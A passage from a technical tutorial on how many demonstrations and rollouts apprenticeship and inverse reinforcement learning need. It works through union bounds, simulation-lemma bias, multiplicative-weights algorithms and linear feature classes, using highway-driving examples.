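|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 877 | 369 | 185 |
| 1,000 | 2,258 | 1,060 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,640 | 1,751 | 876 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5,022 | 2,442 | 1,221 |

With separate bounds, each thousandfold increase in the size of the class adds about 1,382 runs of each kind. Going from a thousand costs to a million therefore raises the requirement from 2,258 to only 3,640 runs of each kind.

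This works because the learner scores the same recordings under every cost. If the expert had to record a new set of drives for each cost, a million costs would take 876 million drives even with unlimited rollouts. Instead, the expert needs hardly any more drives when candidate costs are added, although the learner has more arithmetic to do.

Lazzati and colleagues also need the best possible performance under each reward. Recordings of the expert do not contain this, so their learner has to explore. For a small set of rewards, they run a separate search for each one, and the total number of exploratory runs grows like |R| log(|R|/δ). A thousand rewards therefore take more than a thousand times as much exploration as one, while the number of expert trajectories grows only logarithmically. For larger sets, they explore once for all rewards, and the amount of exploration depends on the number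 of states instead of the number of rewards.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to a list of n_c cost features. They require each feature's estimate to be within ε/(4n_c), so that all the errors together add up to at most ε/4. Their theorem asks for

32 n_c² ln(4n_c/δ) / ((1−γ)ε²)

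trajectories. The factor n_c² comes from the accuracy they demand for each feature, and the union bound contributes only the logarithm. The power of 1−γ is wrong, though. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, so its trajectory range is 2/(1−γ), and Hoeffding's inequality puts (1−γ)² in the denominator. At γ = 0.99 the printed number is too small by a factor of 100.

### When the union bound is wasteful

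The union bound ignores any overlap between failures. If two costs always go wrong on the same recordings, it counts those recordings twice.

Suppose the class consists of 1,000 multiples of the collision cost, with multipliers 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The error in estimating each one is its multiplier times the error for the full collision cost, so if the estimate for the full collision cost is within ε, all the others are too. The class therefore needs 185 drives, the same number as a single cost, while the union bound gives 530.

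A more realistic class has 1,000 weightings of collisions, lane choice and time off the road, each scored between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. The error for any weighting is the same weighted average of the three separate errors, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. Applying the union bound to the three features instead of the 1,000 weightings reduces the number of drives to 240, and adding more weightings does not change that number. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also count features, so the logarithm in their bound contains the number of features even though they allow infinitely many weightings.

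At the other extreme, suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins at the start of each drive and the state records all the results. Cost k is 1 on every step if coin k came up heads and 0 otherwise, so the errors for the 1,000 costs are independent. If each error has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being too large, the chance that at least one is too large is 4.88%, while the union bound gives 5%. Using the exact figure would reduce the number of drives only from 530 to 529. The union bound is exact when no two failures can happen together.

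Correlation between the costs can at most reduce the number of drives needed for N costs to the number needed for one. In the example with 1,000 costs, that would save 345 of the 530 drives. A designer who doesn't know how the costs are related therefore collects at most about three times as many drives as necessary.

### Rollouts from a learned model

So far the rollouts have come from the real environment or a perfect simulator. Many learners instead fit a model of the transition probabilities to recorded data and draw rollouts from the model. The average cost over these rollouts converges to the policy's expected cost in the model, which may differ from J_c(π). Drawing more rollouts does not reduce this bias.

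Its size depends on how wrong the model's transitions are. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. Let α be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true distribution of the next state and the model's.

Now imagine a real car and a simulated car that start in the same state and follow the same policy. As long as they are in the same state, we can let them share the same action and pair their random moves so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that they have separated by step t is then at most 1 − (1−α)^t. Their mean costs at that step differ by at most this chance times c_max − c_min. Weighting each step by γ^t and adding up gives

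|J_c(π) in the model − J_c(π)| ≤ B × γα/(1 − γ + γα).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove this bound by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap at each step, and give a two-state example that attains it exactly. In highway terms, the real car stays in its lane forever at no cost, while the simulated car crashes with probability α at each step and never recovers. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the simulated car's expected cost is 0.83 and the real car's is 0. Running more rollouts in the simulator would not reduce this gap, because they would only estimate the 0.83 more accurately.

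The older bound, known as the simulation lemma, is Bγα/(1−γ). It replaces 1 − (1−α)^t with αt, which exceeds 1 once t is large enough. Since B also contains 1/(1−γ), the older bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.02, with costs between 0 and 1, it allows a bias of 198, although no run can cost more than 100. Lobel and Parr's bound gives 66. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the simulation lemma's dependence on horizon and error is tight, but this holds only when α is small compared with 1−γ. Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is loose for larger errors.

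The bias uses up part of the allowed error. If it is at most β, the sampling error in the gap must stay below ε − β, so ε − β replaces ε in the condition on m and n. The expert's recordings come from the real road, so a matching bias on the expert's side cannot cancel it. For 1,000 costs with B = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, even unlimited rollouts from the model leave these requirements:

| Transition error α | Largest possible bias | Demonstrations needed |
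|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 530 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 639 |
| 0.005 | 0.43 | 1,635 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 17,438 |
| 0.02 | 1.53 | no number is enough |

The guarantee disappears once α exceeds about 0.012. The bias bound does not depend on the number of costs, because α describes the transitions and the bound covers every cost with range at most B.

### How much real data the model needs

Only more data from the real environment can reduce α. Suppose the learner estimates the transitions by counting, and an action taken in some state can lead to 100 next states. About a million observations of that action in that state are enough to bring the average total variation error down to 0.005. Far fewer are enough if most of the probability falls on a few next states. But the learner needs such data for many states, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states that the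 data required to learn a transition model explicitly grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. On the highway, every additional car adds to that dimension.

α does not need to be small everywhere. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* sums the model's one-step errors along real runs of the policy, so errors at states the policy never reaches do not contribute to the sum. The simulation lemma can therefore use the discount-weighted average error along those runs instead of the maximum.

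The data usually come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, so they may not cover the states that the evaluated policy visits. For example, a careful expert never leaves the road, so the expert's recordings don't show how a car gets back onto it, but a half-trained learner may spend much of its time off the road. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data.

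*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) tries to keep both terms small. Its method, Cago, trains robots on rollouts from a learned model and gathers new real data close to the demonstrations, partly by running a policy that copies the expert. Its theorem bounds the model's average error at any step of the simulated rollouts by μ + 2κ + 2ν, where μ is the model's error on the copying policy's runs, κ is the distance between those runs and the demonstrations, and ν is the distance between the expert's real behaviour and the learner's behaviour in the model.

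The theorem bounds the error at every step separately, which its assumptions don't support. Its ν is calculated from discounted averages over whole runs, and at γ = 0.9 the tenth step after the start carries only 3.5% of the weight. The learner could therefore spend that step in a state where the model is completely wrong while ν stays at 0.035. If the demonstrations represent the expert's behaviour well, the assumptions do support a bound on the discounted average error, which is enough to control the bias.

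Lazzati and colleagues work out how much data is enough when the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot explore. For S states and runs of H steps, and leaving out logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the number of recorded runs they need to estimate the transition model is of the order of

H⁴ ln(1/δ) (S + ln(1/δ)) / (ε² d_min).

d_min measures how well the data cover the environment. It is the smallest nonzero probability with which the data-collecting policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. If the rarest pair turns up in one run out of 10,000, the bound is 10,000/H times what it would be if that pair turned up in one run out of H.

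With A actions, a learner that can explore needs on the order of H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² runs, because it can seek out rare situations instead of waiting for them. The offline bound is larger by a factor of H, ignoring logarithms, even when the data are spread evenly over all SA state-action pairs at every step, so that d_min = 1/(SA).

The offline result also concerns a weaker target. A fixed dataset may not cover the whole environment, so Lazzati and colleagues replace their score for each reward with a robust version that accounts for the missing coverage. More runs from the same policy reduce the error in the places it visits, but they provide no data on state-action pairs it never reaches. Their analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and they leave larger ones with linear structure to future work.

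## From accurate cost estimates to a policy as good as the expert

The finite-class theorem gives accurate estimates of one policy's cost under all N candidate cost functions. The learner also has to choose a policy using the same imperfect estimates, so we still need to bound how much worse than the expert the chosen policy can be.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest worst gap

Write G_c(π) for the true cost gap J_c(π) − J_c(expert), and Ĝ_c(π) for its estimate from samples. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth, for all costs in C and all policies in some policy class Π. The learner searches Π for the policy whose largest estimated gap is smallest. The search may stop early, so let π̂ be a policy whose largest estimated gap is within ε_opt of the minimum. Assume also that the true cost c* is in C and the expert's policy is in Π. Then:

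1. G_c*(π̂) ≤ Ĝ_c*(π̂) + ε, because the estimate is accurate.
2. Ĝ_c*(π̂) is at most the largest estimated gap of π̂, because c* is one of the candidates.
3. The largest estimated gap of π̂ is at most that of a copy of the expert, plus ε_opt, because the learner could have chosen the copy.
4. The largest estimated gap of the copy is at most ε, because its true gap is zero under every cost.

Adding these up, the learned policy is worse than the expert by at most 2ε + ε_opt. A total error of ε therefore requires estimates accurate to ε/2, which takes four times as many samples as accuracy ε does.

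The factor of 2 is needed because the learner can do worse than the expert by almost twice the estimation error. Suppose a rival policy truly costs 1.9 more than the expert for collisions and 0.5 less for time off the road. In the recordings, the expert happens to collide more often than usual and leave the road less often, so the estimate of the expert's cost is 1 too high for collisions and 1 too low for time off the road. The rival's estimated gaps are then 0.9 and 0.5, while those of a perfect copy of the expert are −1 and 1. The learner picks the rival because its larger estimated gap is 0.9, compared with 1 for the copy, and so does worse than the expert by 1.9 on collisions.

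Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on how the learner found π̂. They show that the true gap of any policy is at most its largest estimated gap plus ε. For the rival, this bound is exactly 1.9. The bound is useful when ε_opt is unknown, as it usually is with neural networks. Kamoutsi and colleagues point out that popular policy-gradient methods for imitation have no guarantee on the quality of the points they converge to. Users of these methods can still bound the final policy's gap by testing it with fresh rollouts.

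### When a class is too small

If Π doesn't contain the expert's policy, the learner can only compare itself with the best policy in Π. The bound then gains the term

min over π in Π of the max over c in C of G_c(π).

For example, an expert driver sometimes leaves the road to avoid a crash. If every policy in Π stays on the road, some gap may remain no matter how many drives the expert records. The term can also be negative if Π contains a policy that does better than the expert under every candidate cost.

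Suppose the true cost is outside C, but some member of C is within ε_R of it at every state and action. The expected costs of any policy under the two functions then differ by at most ε_R/(1−γ). The gap contains two expected costs, so the bound grows by 2ε_R/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the bound. If the true cost includes something that no candidate measures, such as following distance, ε_R may be large. The learner cannot detect this from its estimated gaps, because they only cover costs in C.

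Kamoutsi and colleagues search over combinations of d fixed features, and their guarantee similarly compares the learned policy with every combination in the search region. Some combinations don't correspond exactly to any policy, so the bound adds a penalty for the mismatch. This penalty contains a factor of 1/ε, so comparisons with mismatched combinations become less useful as the required accuracy increases.

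### Which estimates have to be accurate

The proof needs accurate estimates for many policies at once. How many samples that takes depends on where the samples come from.

The bound on the expert's averages doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so it covers only N estimates, even if Π is infinite and no matter how long the learner trains on the demonstrations.

Suppose the learner tries K policies in turn and draws n new rollouts from each. It may use all the earlier rollouts to choose each policy, but it draws that policy's own rollouts after the choice, so the union bound covers KN estimates.

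A learner with a simulator can instead run every policy on the same n random seeds, each of which determines the start state and every later chance event. The choice of policy then depends on the sample used to evaluate it, so the union bound has to cover all |Π| × N policy-cost pairs.

With 100 states and five actions there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. For B = 10, N = 1,000, an accuracy of 1 for each average and a failure probability of 0.05 for each sample, the numbers are:

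| Sample | Estimates in the union | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 530 |
| Fresh rollouts of 1,000 policies | 1,000 × 1,000 | 876 per policy |
| Shared seeds for every policy | 5¹⁰⁰ × 1,000 | 8,578 seeds |

The shared list of seeds gives a guarantee that covers every policy in Π, as the minimiser argument requires. Fresh rollouts guarantee only that the learner's choice is nearly as good as the best of the K policies it tried, so a separate argument is needed to show that those K include a good one. The shared list doesn't save computing time, because the learner still has to run each policy it tries on all 8,578 seeds.

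On a real road, the learner can't replay the same chance events. It could record runs with random actions and reweight them to estimate the cost of another policy, but the weights can be very large. If the learner chose uniformly among five actions when recording, a run that matches a deterministic policy for ten steps gets a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The range of the reweighted costs can grow by up to that factor, and the required sample size can grow by up to the square of that factor.

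### A game between costs and policies

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give an algorithm that produces a sequence of policies with a performance guarantee relative to the expert. In their version of the game between costs and policies, a cost player assigns weights to the candidate costs, and a policy player responds with a policy.

They state it for k reward features between −1 and 1 and a true reward that is a weighted average of the features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Reversing the signs turns the features into N = k costs with trajectory range B = 2/(1−γ). As with estimation errors, the gap under a weighted average of costs is at most the largest gap under any single cost, so the learner only has to control N gaps.

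The inputs are the Markov decision process without its reward, the expert's average cost under each of the N costs, and the number of rounds K. All costs start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It scales the weights to sum to 1 and combines the costs into one weighted cost.
2. It finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the weighted cost.
3. It calculates or estimates the policy's expected cost under each of the N costs and subtracts the expert's average to get a gap.
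4. It multiplies the weight of each cost by β raised to the power (2 − (1−γ) × gap)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln N/K)).

The power lies between 0 and 1 and β is below 1, so every weight shrinks, but the weights on costs with large gaps shrink the least. After scaling, the costs under which the policy did badly have a larger share of the total weight.

The weights change only slightly in each round. Suppose there are two costs, 200 rounds and γ = 0.99, and the first policy has a gap of 20 for collisions and −20 for time off the road. The weight on collisions then rises from 0.5 to 0.502. If the gaps stayed the same, it would reach 0.6 after 50 rounds.

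The algorithm returns a mixture of all K policies. To use it, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so the mixture's expected cost is the average of the K policies' expected costs.

### Why the mixture does as well as the expert

The guarantee combines two facts. In each round, the policy is optimal for that round's weighted cost, so its weighted gap is at most zero. Over K rounds, the cost player does almost as well as it would have with all its weight on the worst cost from the start.

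To prove the fact about the cost player, let g_t(i) be the gap under cost i in round t, and let w_t(i) be the scaled weight. Apart from a factor common to all costs, the update multiplies each weight by exp(λ g_t(i)) for some step size λ > 0. Every gap lies between −B and B. The bound on the mean of an exponential from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, applied to an interval of width 2B, shows that in round t the total weight grows by a factor of at most

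exp( λ × (weighted gap in round t) + λ²B²/2 ).

The total starts at N. After K rounds it is at least as large as the weight of cost i alone, which is exp(λ × (sum of the g_t(i))). Taking logarithms and dividing by λK gives

average gap under cost i ≤ average weighted gap + ln N/(λK) + λB²/2.

The last two terms are smallest at λ = √(2 ln N/K)/B, where they add up to B√(2 ln N/K). This quantity is the cost player's average regret, the amount it loses by not knowing the worst cost in advance. Since the weighted gaps are at most zero, the mixture is worse than the expert by at most B√(2 ln N/K) under every cost at once. To bring that down to ε, it is enough to run

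K ≥ 2B² ln N/ε²

rounds. The number of policies in the problem doesn't appear. Nor does the proof assume that the expert's policy belongs to a class, because the planner searches all policies and an optimal policy is at least as good as the expert.

With B = 2/(1−γ), the formula becomes 8 ln N/(ε(1−γ))². Theorem 2 of Syed and Schapire gives the same bound with 4.5 in place of 8, which the argument above doesn't prove. The number of rounds in Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm grows like k ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with ln k here.

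### The error budget

In practice the planner is imperfect, the recordings stop early, and the learner has only estimates of the expected costs. Syed and Schapire's theorem accounts for all these errors in a single bound. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) also analyses the algorithm with approximate steps.

| Source of error | Size | Share of the total ε |
|---|---|---|
| True cost outside the class | ε_R per step | 2ε_R/(1−γ) |
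| Recordings cut short | ε_H | 2ε_H |
| Policy not quite optimal for the weighted cost | ε_P | ε_P |
| Estimates of the learner's own expected costs | ε_F | 2ε_F |
| Finite demonstrations and finite rounds | ε′ each | 3ε′ |

As in the minimiser argument, errors in expected costs count twice, because they can distort the algorithm's choices while it runs and then the comparison under the true cost. The planning error counts once, because it only affects the weighted gap. The 3ε′ is 2ε′ for the demonstrations plus ε′ for the cost player's regret.

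For example, suppose there are three costs, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, and the total error allowed is 10, a twentieth of the range of 200. Setting ε_R = 0.005, ε_H = 0.25, ε_P = 0.5 and ε_F = 0.5 uses 3 of the 10 and leaves ε′ = 2.33. The theorem then requires 9,081 rounds and 17,587 demonstrations of 600 steps each. If the true cost differed from the closest cost in the class by 0.05 per step, that difference alone would use all 10.

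The theorem also allows the learner to beat the expert. It guarantees that the learner's value is at least the expert's, plus v*, minus ε. The value of the game, v*, is the margin by which the best mixture beats the expert under the worst weights, and it is never negative.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and averaged 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while the multiplicative-weights policy drove just as fast but averaged 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions per second and 8 departures from the road. The multiplicative-weights policy drove at medium speed, with no collisions or departures from the road.

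The improvement comes from assuming that collisions are bad. If the expert wanted to hit other cars, the learned policy would fail at the task. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is zero and the algorithm imitates the expert.

The learner may not be able to replace the mixture with a single policy. Syed and Schapire note that the guarantee must hold for at least one policy in the mixture. This is true for the real cost, but the learner doesn't know which policy it is. For example, one policy might have gaps of 10 and −10 under two possible costs, and another might have gaps of −10 and 10. Whichever cost is true, one of them beats the expert by 10 and the other does worse by 10.

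With known transitions, the learner can avoid this by averaging the K policies' discounted visit frequencies for each state-action pair. In each state, it then chooses actions in proportion to these averages. By a result that Kamoutsi and colleagues use, this single policy has the same visit frequencies as the mixture, so its expected cost is the same under every cost function. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gets a single policy by building a linear-programming planner into the algorithm.

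Known transitions are a strong assumption. Syed and Schapire sketch how to drop it by estimating transitions from the expert's demonstrations and sending every rarely seen state-action pair to a "dead state". The number of demonstrations this requires grows with the cube of the number of states, so the learner loses the main benefit of a bound that depends only on the class of cost functions.

### How many rollouts in total?

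Suppose a planner supplies the policies, and the learner estimates their expected costs from simulator rollouts. The obvious plan is to estimate every policy's costs to accuracy ε. The algorithm needs K = 2B² ln N/ε² rounds, and the union bound over KN averages requires

n ≥ (B²/(2ε²)) ln(2KN/δ)

rollouts in each. Multiplying gives a total of

(B⁴/ε⁴) × ln N × ln(2KN/δ).

With B = 10, N = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1,382 rounds of 892 rollouts each, or about 1.23 million rollouts in total.

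*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) contains a theorem with the same growth. Its algorithm adjusts a reward by gradient steps and returns the average of the resulting rewards. For one expert, it takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, each using on the order of 1/ε² rollouts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

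The final guarantee concerns the average over all K policies, so the learner doesn't need an accurate cost estimate for each one. It can draw a single rollout per round and update the weights with that rollout's discounted costs. The regret bound still holds because it applies to any sequence of numbers between −B and B, including noisy ones.

What remains is the difference between the average observed cost and the average expected cost. The rounds are not independent, because the weights and the policy depend on earlier rollouts. However, once the learner has fixed the policy for a round, the error in that round has mean zero and lies in an interval of width B. A running sum of such errors is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. Hoeffding's proof carries over if we take the mean of the last round's exponential given the earlier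 rounds, bound it by exp(λ²B²/8), and then repeat this for the round before. The result is Azuma's inequality. For one direction of error,

P( average error over K rounds ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2Kε²/B²).

The learner needs this for N + 1 sequences: the errors under each of the N costs, and the errors in the weighted cost. The union bound gives

K ≥ (B²/(2ε²)) ln((N+1)/δ).

The regret bound also requires on the order of B² ln N/ε² rounds. With one rollout per round, the total number of rollouts is therefore of order B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, instead of B⁴/ε⁴.

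In the example, 1,382 rollouts are enough to reduce the regret to 1, and they bound each average error by 0.6. The plan with 892 times as many rollouts bounded each error by only 1. Its estimates were much better than that on average over the rounds, but the union bound over separate rounds does not reflect this. Pooling all 1.23 million rollouts in one martingale would give an error bound of 0.02. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) pools samples in this way, so its statistical error falls with the square root of the total number of samples across all rounds.

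One rollout per round guarantees the performance of the mixture but gives almost no information about any individual policy, so the learner can't use those estimates to pick the best of the K policies. The learner also still needs the full set of demonstrations.

*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that requests two new trajectories from the expert in every round instead of a large set of demonstrations at the start. It uses average reward per step instead of discounted cost. The method suits an expert who is always available, since the number of demonstrations grows with the number of rounds.

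### Finding a good policy can take exponentially longer than evaluating one

None of these totals include planning. If the learner doesn't know the transitions, the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round to find an optimal policy for the weighted cost.

*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaces the full solution with a policy player that improves a little in each round. Its proof bounds the learner's regret by the sum of the policy player's regret, the cost player's regret, and an error from the finite expert data. Of these three terms, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound only the error from the expert data. The policy player's regret depends on how well that player explores.

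Swamy and colleagues use a tree to show how bad this can be. Each node has A actions leading to A different nodes, and a run ends at a leaf after H steps. The reward class contains one function for each leaf, which equals 1 at that leaf and 0 everywhere else. The expert always takes the leftmost action, and the true reward is 1 at the leftmost leaf.

The problem is statistically easy. With five actions and 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ leaves, about 95 trillion, and the same number of reward functions. By the finite-class theorem, 288 demonstrations are still enough to estimate the expert's expected reward under every function to within 0.25, because the logarithm of 5²⁰ is only about 32. In fact, one demonstration is enough, since the expert always ends at the same leaf. Likewise, one rollout of any deterministic policy determines its reward under every function.

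But a learner that searches from the root gets no guidance until it reaches the rewarding leaf. Swamy and colleagues prove that the standard algorithms need on the order of A^H interactions to get within half of the best possible value, whether they repeatedly solve for the latest reward function or for the average of all reward functions so far.

The difficulty comes from those algorithms, not from imitation itself. The demonstration shows which action to take at every node on the way to the leaf, so a learner that copied those actions would solve the problem immediately. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstration to choose a reward but does not use it when searching for a policy.

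### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues also use the demonstrations in the search. Their method learns a separate policy for each of the H steps, starting with the last. For step t, it places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step, takes one action uniformly at random, and then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. In the tree, the learner starts one action away from the rewarding leaf and finds it about once in A tries. It then does the same from one level higher.

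Each batch of runs is shared by all the candidate policies for step t, so the union bound covers |Π| × |F| pairs of a policy and a reward function, where F is the reward class. To evaluate a candidate policy, the learner reweights each run by the probability that the candidate would have taken the random action, divided by 1/A. Only one action needs reweighting, so the weight is at most A, compared with A^H for a whole run of random actions. (The proof prints the maximum weight as 1/A, but its later steps use A.)

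With rewards between −1 and 1, Swamy and colleagues take the range of a reweighted total to be of order HA. Putting this into their version of the finite-class theorem gives on the order of

(H²A²/ε²) log(|Π||F|/δ)

runs for each step. A run can take H interactions, so the bound on interactions is of order H³A²/ε² for each step, times the same logarithm. The method repeats this H times, and the total is still polynomial. The bound is larger than it needs to be, because ε measures an error that has already been divided by H, while the range HA has not. Dividing the range by H as well would remove a factor of H².

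This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. If the average training error over the steps is ε̄, the learned policies can be worse than the expert by up to ε̄H². One factor of H appears because the division shrinks each step's error by a factor of H, and the other comes from adding the errors over H steps.

An example with a cliff shows that the H² factor can't be improved for this method. Suppose the learner makes a mistake at the first step with probability εH, falls off the cliff, and then incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. In training, it starts the later steps from the expert's states, which are never past the cliff, and copies the expert perfectly there, so its average training error is only ε. Its expected loss is about εH × H = εH².

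This loss changes the comparison with the tree at H = 20, where reducing the gap to 0.5 requires an average training error of 0.00125. With five actions, δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, the printed bound is about 170 trillion interactions, more than the number of leaves. Removing the unnecessary H² reduces it to about 430 billion, fewer than the number of leaves. At H = 40, even the printed bound is much smaller than the tree, with about 10¹⁷ interactions compared with 10²⁸ leaves.

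Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions, also has a worst-case loss that grows with H², and it needs no interactions. But by running the later policies, a learner can tell which mistakes matter. Swamy and colleagues describe a grid with three rows in which the expert stays in the middle and the aim is to avoid the bottom row. If the learned policy for the second step sometimes moves down, a learner that clones the expert's first step goes straight ahead and may end up in the bottom row. A learner that has tried the later policies moves up first, so the mistake only takes it back to the middle.

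Starting every run from the true start state makes the loss grow with H instead of H², but brings back the search problem. So Swamy and colleagues also propose a hybrid called FILTER, which starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the true start state. Its loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, where each bound is calculated from a different training error. They can't say how a given mix of starts affects the two errors.

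FILTER found good policies with markedly fewer interactions than the standard method on four of the five simulated control tasks tested. On the walking and running tasks, starting half the runs from the expert's states worked better than starting all of them there. On the maze tasks, where exploration is harder, starting every run from the expert's states worked best.

All versions need a simulator that can start from any recorded state. On the highway, this means putting the car and the surrounding traffic back where they were in the middle of a recorded drive, which is impossible on a real road.

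## Infinite classes: linear, tabular and neural-network costs

The finite-class theorem covers a list of N cost functions, but most learners search a continuous range, such as every weighting of a few features or every setting of a neural network's weights. The union bound is useless when N is infinite. Many infinite classes still need only finitely many demonstrations, because similar cost functions have similar estimation errors.

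### Weighted averages need no extra demonstrations

Expected cost is linear in the cost function. If c is a weighted sum of c₁, …, c_N, then its expected cost, empirical average and error are the same weighted sums of the corresponding values for c₁, …, c_N. A guarantee for the N costs therefore also covers all their weighted averages, such as the weightings of collisions, lane choice and time off the road, without more demonstrations.

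For other weights, the error for c is at most W times the largest of the N errors, where W is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the true highway cost is 3 for each step in collision plus 2 for each step off the road, and the learner has estimated the cost of each feature to within 1. Then W is 5, so the estimate of the true cost is accurate to within 5. Bringing it to within 1 takes 25 times as many drives.

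*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* uses this property to replace the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class with a weaker one, that the reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions in the class. The smallest possible sum of the absolute weights is called the compatible coefficient, and it multiplies every error in the paper's guarantee for the learned policy. A reward equal to 10 times a single function can therefore have a coefficient of 10, although the paper describes the coefficient as the minimum number of functions needed to represent the reward. A richer class can reduce the coefficient but usually increases the sampling error.

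### Linear costs and the factor k

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. Each feature takes values between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. They call a policy's vector of expected discounted feature sums its feature expectations. The expert's feature expectations determine its expected reward under every weighting.

Each feature's discounted sum lies in an interval of width 1/(1−γ). By the finite-class theorem, all k estimates are within τ of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

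m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²(1−γ)²).

The algorithm looks for a mixture of policies whose feature expectations are close to the expert's in Euclidean distance. Abbeel and Ng divide the allowed error ε equally between the sampling error and the distance at which the algorithm stops. If each of the k estimates is off by τ, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true vectors is τ√k. To keep it below ε/2 they set τ = ε/(2√k), and the condition becomes

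m ≥ (2k/(ε(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ).

This is their theorem on the number of demonstrations. The factor k in front comes entirely from the √k in the conversion to Euclidean distance.

The conversion is unnecessary for the weights they allow. Since the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the error in the expected reward is at most the largest error in any single feature, so τ = ε/2 is enough:

m ≥ (2/(ε(1−γ))²) ln(2k/δ).

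One of their experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, with one feature to mark each block. For γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, so that ε(1−γ) is 0.1, their theorem gives 100,452 trajectories, while the condition without the factor k gives 1,570.

Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm has the same kind of guarantee. They also control the largest feature error, so their bound contains k only in the logarithm. With ε divided equally among their three main sources of error, the bound gives 14,126 trajectories, nine times 1,570. Dividing ε by three instead of two accounts for a factor of 2.25. The remaining factor of 4 arises because their features lie between −1 and 1, which doubles the range.

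They also believe the smaller count applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel. This is easy to show if some mixture of policies has exactly the estimated feature expectations. The algorithm can then get within ε/2 of the estimate, and the estimate is off by at most ε/2 under any allowed weighting. But noise can produce an estimate that no mixture attains. For example, the recorded drives might contain more lane changes than any policy could make with so few collisions. The closest attainable point in Euclidean distance may then be further from the true expectations than the largest error in any one feature's estimate.

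A learner can avoid this by minimising the largest difference in any feature instead of the Euclidean distance. The expert's policy differs from the estimate by at most ε/2 in every feature, so the minimising policy does too, and its true difference from the expert is at most ε in every feature. With known transitions and an exact minimiser, 1,570 trajectories are enough whether or not any policy attains the estimate.

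### Weights of limited Euclidean length

Abbeel and Ng's theory limits the sum of the absolute weights, but their implementation limits the weights' Euclidean length to 1, which allows many more reward functions. With 64 features, for example, every weight can be 1/8, so a state where all the features equal 1 has a reward of 8.

For this class, the largest error over all weightings equals the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true feature expectations, so we can bound that distance directly instead of bounding each feature first. The variance of each feature's discounted sum is at most a quarter of the squared range, or 1/(4(1−γ)²). Averaging over m independent runs divides this variance by m. Summing over the k features gives the mean squared distance, so the mean distance is at most √k/(2(1−γ)√m).

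To bound the distance with high probability as well, we need McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent runs. If replacing any one run changes the function by at most b, the chance that the function exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(mb²)). Here b is √k/((1−γ)m). With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is therefore at most

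(√k/((1−γ)√m)) × (½ + √(½ ln(1/δ))).

For k = 64 and the same ε and δ as before, bringing the distance down to ε/2 takes 76,077 trajectories. The bound no longer contains the logarithm of k, but it still contains a factor of k. That factor is justified for general features because a reward in this class can have a range as large as √k per step, and the number of trajectories given by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range.

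The grid is a special case because exactly one feature equals 1 in each state. A run's k discounted sums are then non-negative and add up to 1/(1−γ), so their vector has length at most 1/(1−γ), and two such vectors are at most √2/(1−γ) apart. The same argument now gives

m ≥ 4(1 + √ln(1/δ))² / (ε(1−γ))²,

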